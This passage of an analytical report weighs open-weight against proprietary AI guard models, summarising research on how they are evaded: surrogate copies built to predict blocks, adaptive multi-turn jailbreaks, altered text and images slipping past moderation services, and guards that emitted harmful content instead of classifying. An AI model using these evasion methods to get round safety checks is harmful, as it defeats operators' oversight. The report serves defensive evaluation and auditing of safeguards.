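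The institute concludes that defences which examine one exchange at a time will struggle against such an attack, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. An attacker who learns so little from each attempt will probably need many attempts, which gives the operator a chance to notice. Anthropic and OpenAI already monitor accounts for repeated attempts.

Hiding a guard's weights and scores slows an attacker down, but much of the protection comes from the operator being able to watch the attempts. The operator of an open-weight guard can watch its traffic too, but the attacker can practise on a private copy first and send only the attempts most likely to work.

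### Whether attacks carry over

Someone who can't study a proprietary guard could study an open one instead and hope that the same attacks work on both. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tests four image guards using safe images altered to make a guard flag them. The altered images fooled the guard they were made for 76% to 86% of the time, but the other guards only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the guards process images. This is strong evidence that images precisely tuned to fool one such guard rarely fool another. It is weaker evidence about text jailbreaks, and the experiment tested for false alarms rather than missed harm.

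An attacker can also build a copy of the proprietary guard from the outside. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) finds that such a copy could predict which prompts ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 would block, even when the prompts were of a different kind from those used to train it. For DeepSeek and Qwen3, the copy scored a blocked prompt higher than an allowed one 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting a guard's decisions does not by itself evade them, but a good copy would let an attacker discard attempts likely to be blocked without sending them to the service, where the owner might notice.

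These results are compatible because an input tuned to one guard's exact weights may fail against another guard, while general knowledge of what guards tend to miss remains useful.

### The case for openness

Computer security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Secrets leak, and a defence that depends on one may then fail suddenly. Nasr and colleagues follow this principle in their tests, and they urge developers to make it easy for others to test new defences by attacking them.

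But guard models differ from encryption methods, which can be public because their security rests on a secret key that the user can replace if someone steals it. A guard model has no such key, so anyone with its weights and settings can compute its output for any text. Keeping the policy or threshold private hides a little, but an attacker can still learn a great deal about the guard without knowing either. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good reason to test guards against well-informed attackers, but a weaker reason to publish their weights.

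Publishing a guard model's weights lets outsiders find faults that ordinary testing might miss. When Young tested ten open-weight guards, two of them, from NVIDIA and IBM, sometimes responded to an attack by writing harmful content instead of classifying the prompt. Anyone can download both models, check the result and try to repair them.

Faults in proprietary guards can stay hidden from the customers who rely on them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API scored only the opening part of a long text, a limit missing from its published documentation. They caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than most companies do about their services, which made its faults easier to document. Nobody has comparable evidence about services whose owners disclose less.

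The main objection to openness is that attackers also learn about published flaws, and each installed copy keeps the flaw until its operator repairs or replaces it. The benefit of outside testing therefore depends on operators acting on what the testers find.

Wang and colleagues also warn that guards that explain their decisions may give attackers new ways to attack. An attacker learns more from an explanation of why a guard blocked a prompt than from the verdict alone. But the operator can keep explanations in internal logs, where they help staff find mistakes, and show the user only a refusal.

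### Open and proprietary guards under the same attack

Few studies attack open and proprietary guards in the same way. Nasr and colleagues did so with four detectors of injected instructions, three of which anyone can download and one of which is Google's proprietary Model Armor. Their automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor, Meta's Prompt Guard and a detector from ProtectAI, and 71% against PIGuard. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious reason to overstate Model Armor's weaknesses.

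The attacker received the verdict and confidence score from every detector, including Model Armor. The test therefore shows that a proprietary classifier isn't necessarily harder to defeat when attackers get the same feedback, but it doesn't measure how much Google could gain by withholding that feedback. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker ample computing power, to find out whether each defence could fail rather than how much effort it would take to defeat. Their results are therefore consistent with the argument that secrecy increases the effort an attack requires.

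They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, the automated attack succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, although they often had limited information about the system. Keeping the design secret doesn't seem to hinder hundreds of people much, though a single attacker would probably do worse.

Kang and colleagues compared four open-weight guards with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model, which did well in their ordinary benchmark. They took harmful items that all five guards had caught and altered them to get past the guards. The table gives the percentage of altered items that each guard missed. They call this the attack success rate, but it describes only the guards, because an attack could succeed without a main model answering it.

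| Guard | Type | Average | Finance | Code generation | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Open-weight | 19.8 | 3.6 | 21.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | Proprietary | 64.5 | 33.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | Open-weight | 67.7 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | Open-weight | 77.6 | 58.8 | 97.0 | 91.9 |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | Open-weight | 92.8 | 84.2 | 99.0 | 96.6 |

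GPT-4o, the only proprietary model tested, came second of five, behind an open-weight guard. The open-weight guards differ from one another far more than GPT-4o differs from the middle of the group. These results aren't enough to tell whether open-weight or proprietary guards are more robust, because the test included only one proprietary model and none of the moderation services from Microsoft, Amazon or OpenAI.

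Scores on unaltered text also predicted robustness poorly. On unaltered financial items, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 5B had nearly equal F1 scores, 86.5 and 85.0. After the alterations, WildGuard missed 4% of the items in this test and Granite Guardian missed 84%.

WildGuard's published F1 and recall imply that about 98% of the unaltered financial items it flagged were unsafe, so its success in finance doesn't come from flagging everything. But Kang and colleagues altered only harmful items, so their results can't show whether WildGuard recognised the harm despite the alterations or reacted to the alterations themselves. If it reacted to the alterations, it would also block harmless text altered in the same way. Testing it on altered harmless items, like those used to train DARWIN's guard, would distinguish the two explanations.

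### Severe harms

Kang and colleagues also found that guards resisted attack better on more serious harms. They base this on items drawn from the European Union's AI Act, which bans some practices outright, such as manipulating people through techniques they can't perceive, and regulates others less strictly. After the alterations, WildGuard missed almost none of the items about banned practices but many more of those about matters such as bias in insurance. The other guards showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because severe harms are easier to recognise and developers train guards less thoroughly on milder ones.

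"Severe" here means that a European law bans the practice. The term doesn't cover help with weapons, where a single failure may be too many. The pattern would be reassuring if it held generally, because the failures would mostly be ones an operator can tolerate.

Alecci and colleagues tested altered images of sexual content, violence and self-harm on OpenAI's moderation service. The self-harm images got through most often, though few people would consider self-harm the least serious of the three. This result gives reason to doubt that moderation services protect best against the most serious harms, so a company that needs protection against a particular severe harm should test for it directly.

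### Attackers who change course

Wang and colleagues tested the guards in their survey against nine kinds of attack, with Llama-3-8B as the main model. The table gives attack success rates for each guard combined with the main model. Two of the attacks take place over several turns of conversation, one using a fixed set of prompts and the other adapting as the conversation proceeds.

| Guard | Average of nine attacks | Fixed conversation | Adaptive conversation |
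|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 22.7% | 22.0% | 91% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 22.5% | 91% |
| WildGuard, checking prompts | 14.3% | 15.0% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 14.3% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1% | 10.7% | 95% |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 11.8% | 64% |

GuardReasoner cut the attack success rate by about half in the fixed conversations when it checked answers, but most guards made no difference in the adaptive ones. The small increases in success rate over the unguarded model are probably noise, since there were only 100 requests and the attack took a different course each time.

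Wang and colleagues ran every guard themselves, so the table doesn't compare them with company-run services. The results are still relevant to the case for keeping weights secret, because an attacker who adapts during a conversation can work from the system's replies and doesn't need the guard's weights. Hiding the weights would probably not have stopped these attacks, but an operator might have stopped them by noticing that one account kept returning to the same dangerous subject.

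Gradient Cuff, the one partial exception, examines how the main model's internal calculations respond to a prompt. Only someone with the main model's weights can use it, so in this case open weights help the defender. A company can build a similar defence for a model it keeps secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with classifiers that read their own models' activations, but customers who reach a model only through a service can't add one themselves. Gradient Cuff also wrongly blocked 8.3% of a set of ordinary questions, more than any other guard Wang and colleagues tested.

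### Simple alterations to images

Alecci and colleagues made simple changes to images that commercial services had flagged and recorded how many of the changed images got through. They used no feedback and knew nothing about the services' models, whereas the argument for secrecy assumes that attackers need feedback.

The main comparison used 1,000 pornographic images, because all three services screen for pornography. It counted only images that a service had flagged before they were changed, so the results measure robustness rather than accuracy on the originals. The table gives results for one fixed change and one of adjustable strength, which was set as high as possible while keeping each image above 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

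| Service | Flagged before any change | Got through after fixed change | Got through after adjustable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 6.3% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 8.1% | 30.4% |

The fixed change got about 423 images past Amazon's service, 62 past Google's and 74 past OpenAI's. Alecci and colleagues had to turn Amazon's and Google's outputs into a simple verdict, which could affect the comparison. For Amazon, they treated an image as unsafe if the service returned any warning label. A customer who ignored some of those labels would have let more images through.

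Two other fixed changes got fewer than 5% of the images past any of the services. But OpenAI's service did worse on other material. The fixed change that let 8% of the pornographic images through also let through 35% of a mixed set showing sexual content, violence and self-harm, and 21% of a set of memes. Testing on one kind of image can therefore make a service look much more robust than it is.

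Amazon and Google don't disclose enough to identify the design of their models, and none of the three companies has released the weights. Withholding this information didn't protect the services from changes that anyone could easily apply to thousands of images. The results don't show that proprietary guards are weaker than open ones, because Alecci and colleagues tested no open-weight guard. They name LLaVAGuard and ShieldGemma 2, two open-weight models for screening images, as targets for future work. Running the same images through those models would allow a direct comparison at little cost to a team with suitable hardware.

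### What outsiders can verify

A researcher with an open-weight guard can record exactly which file they tested, try it at every threshold and repeat the test years later. But they can't confirm how a particular company uses it, because the company may have retrained it or given it a different policy. Hartmann and colleagues add that people who write policies for guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma track versions no more carefully than the owners of hosted services do. A published result for such a guard should therefore include the full policy text as well as the model's name.

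Researchers can measure a hosted service's verdicts but often can't explain them. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The cause might have been the training texts, the annotators or their instructions, and nobody outside the company could tell which. An open-weight guard with secret training data presents much the same problem, although researchers can at least examine its weights.

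Owners can make a hosted service easier to check. OpenAI's document from June 2026 calls its moderation model Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 and gives test results from the model's release on that date. The results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, on a scale where 1 is a perfect balance of precision and recall at every threshold. The dated name suggests that OpenAI had kept the same model in service for about 20 months, but outsiders can't compare the model files to confirm this.

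A thorough audit of the guards inside a chatbot depends on the owner's cooperation. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. UK AISI confirms that its evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems benefited from non-public tools and details. These audits probably reveal far more than tests through an ordinary account, but other researchers can't repeat them without the same access. OpenAI describes its agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary, so it could presumably end them.

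Outside checks also vary in how independent they are. Anthropic built a classifier for dangerous questions about nuclear technology with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. To validate it, Anthropic wrote hundreds of test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. The NNSA's expertise makes this useful evidence that Anthropic had correctly distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones, but it is weak evidence of robustness because Anthropic chose the prompts and ran the test itself.

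Unannounced changes make attack results on hosted services especially hard to repeat. Suppose one team reports in March that an attack gets past a guard 60% of the time, and another team finds in June that it works only 5% of the time. The owner may have fixed the weakness or made the guard stricter about everything, or the first team may have made a mistake. The second team can't test the March version to find out.

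When Perspective's retraining changed the ranking of language models, one moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same. A control set, a fixed collection of texts that researchers rescore each time they test, would help them detect such changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* recommends one for any benchmark that keeps adding new models, with a full rescoring whenever the control results change.

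For attack tests, the control set should contain harmless texts as well as plainly harmful ones. If the guard in the example was flagging many more of the harmless texts by June, its owner had probably made it stricter in general. If those results stayed the same but the attack stopped working, a targeted repair is more likely. The second team could then try variants of the attack to see how far the repair extends.
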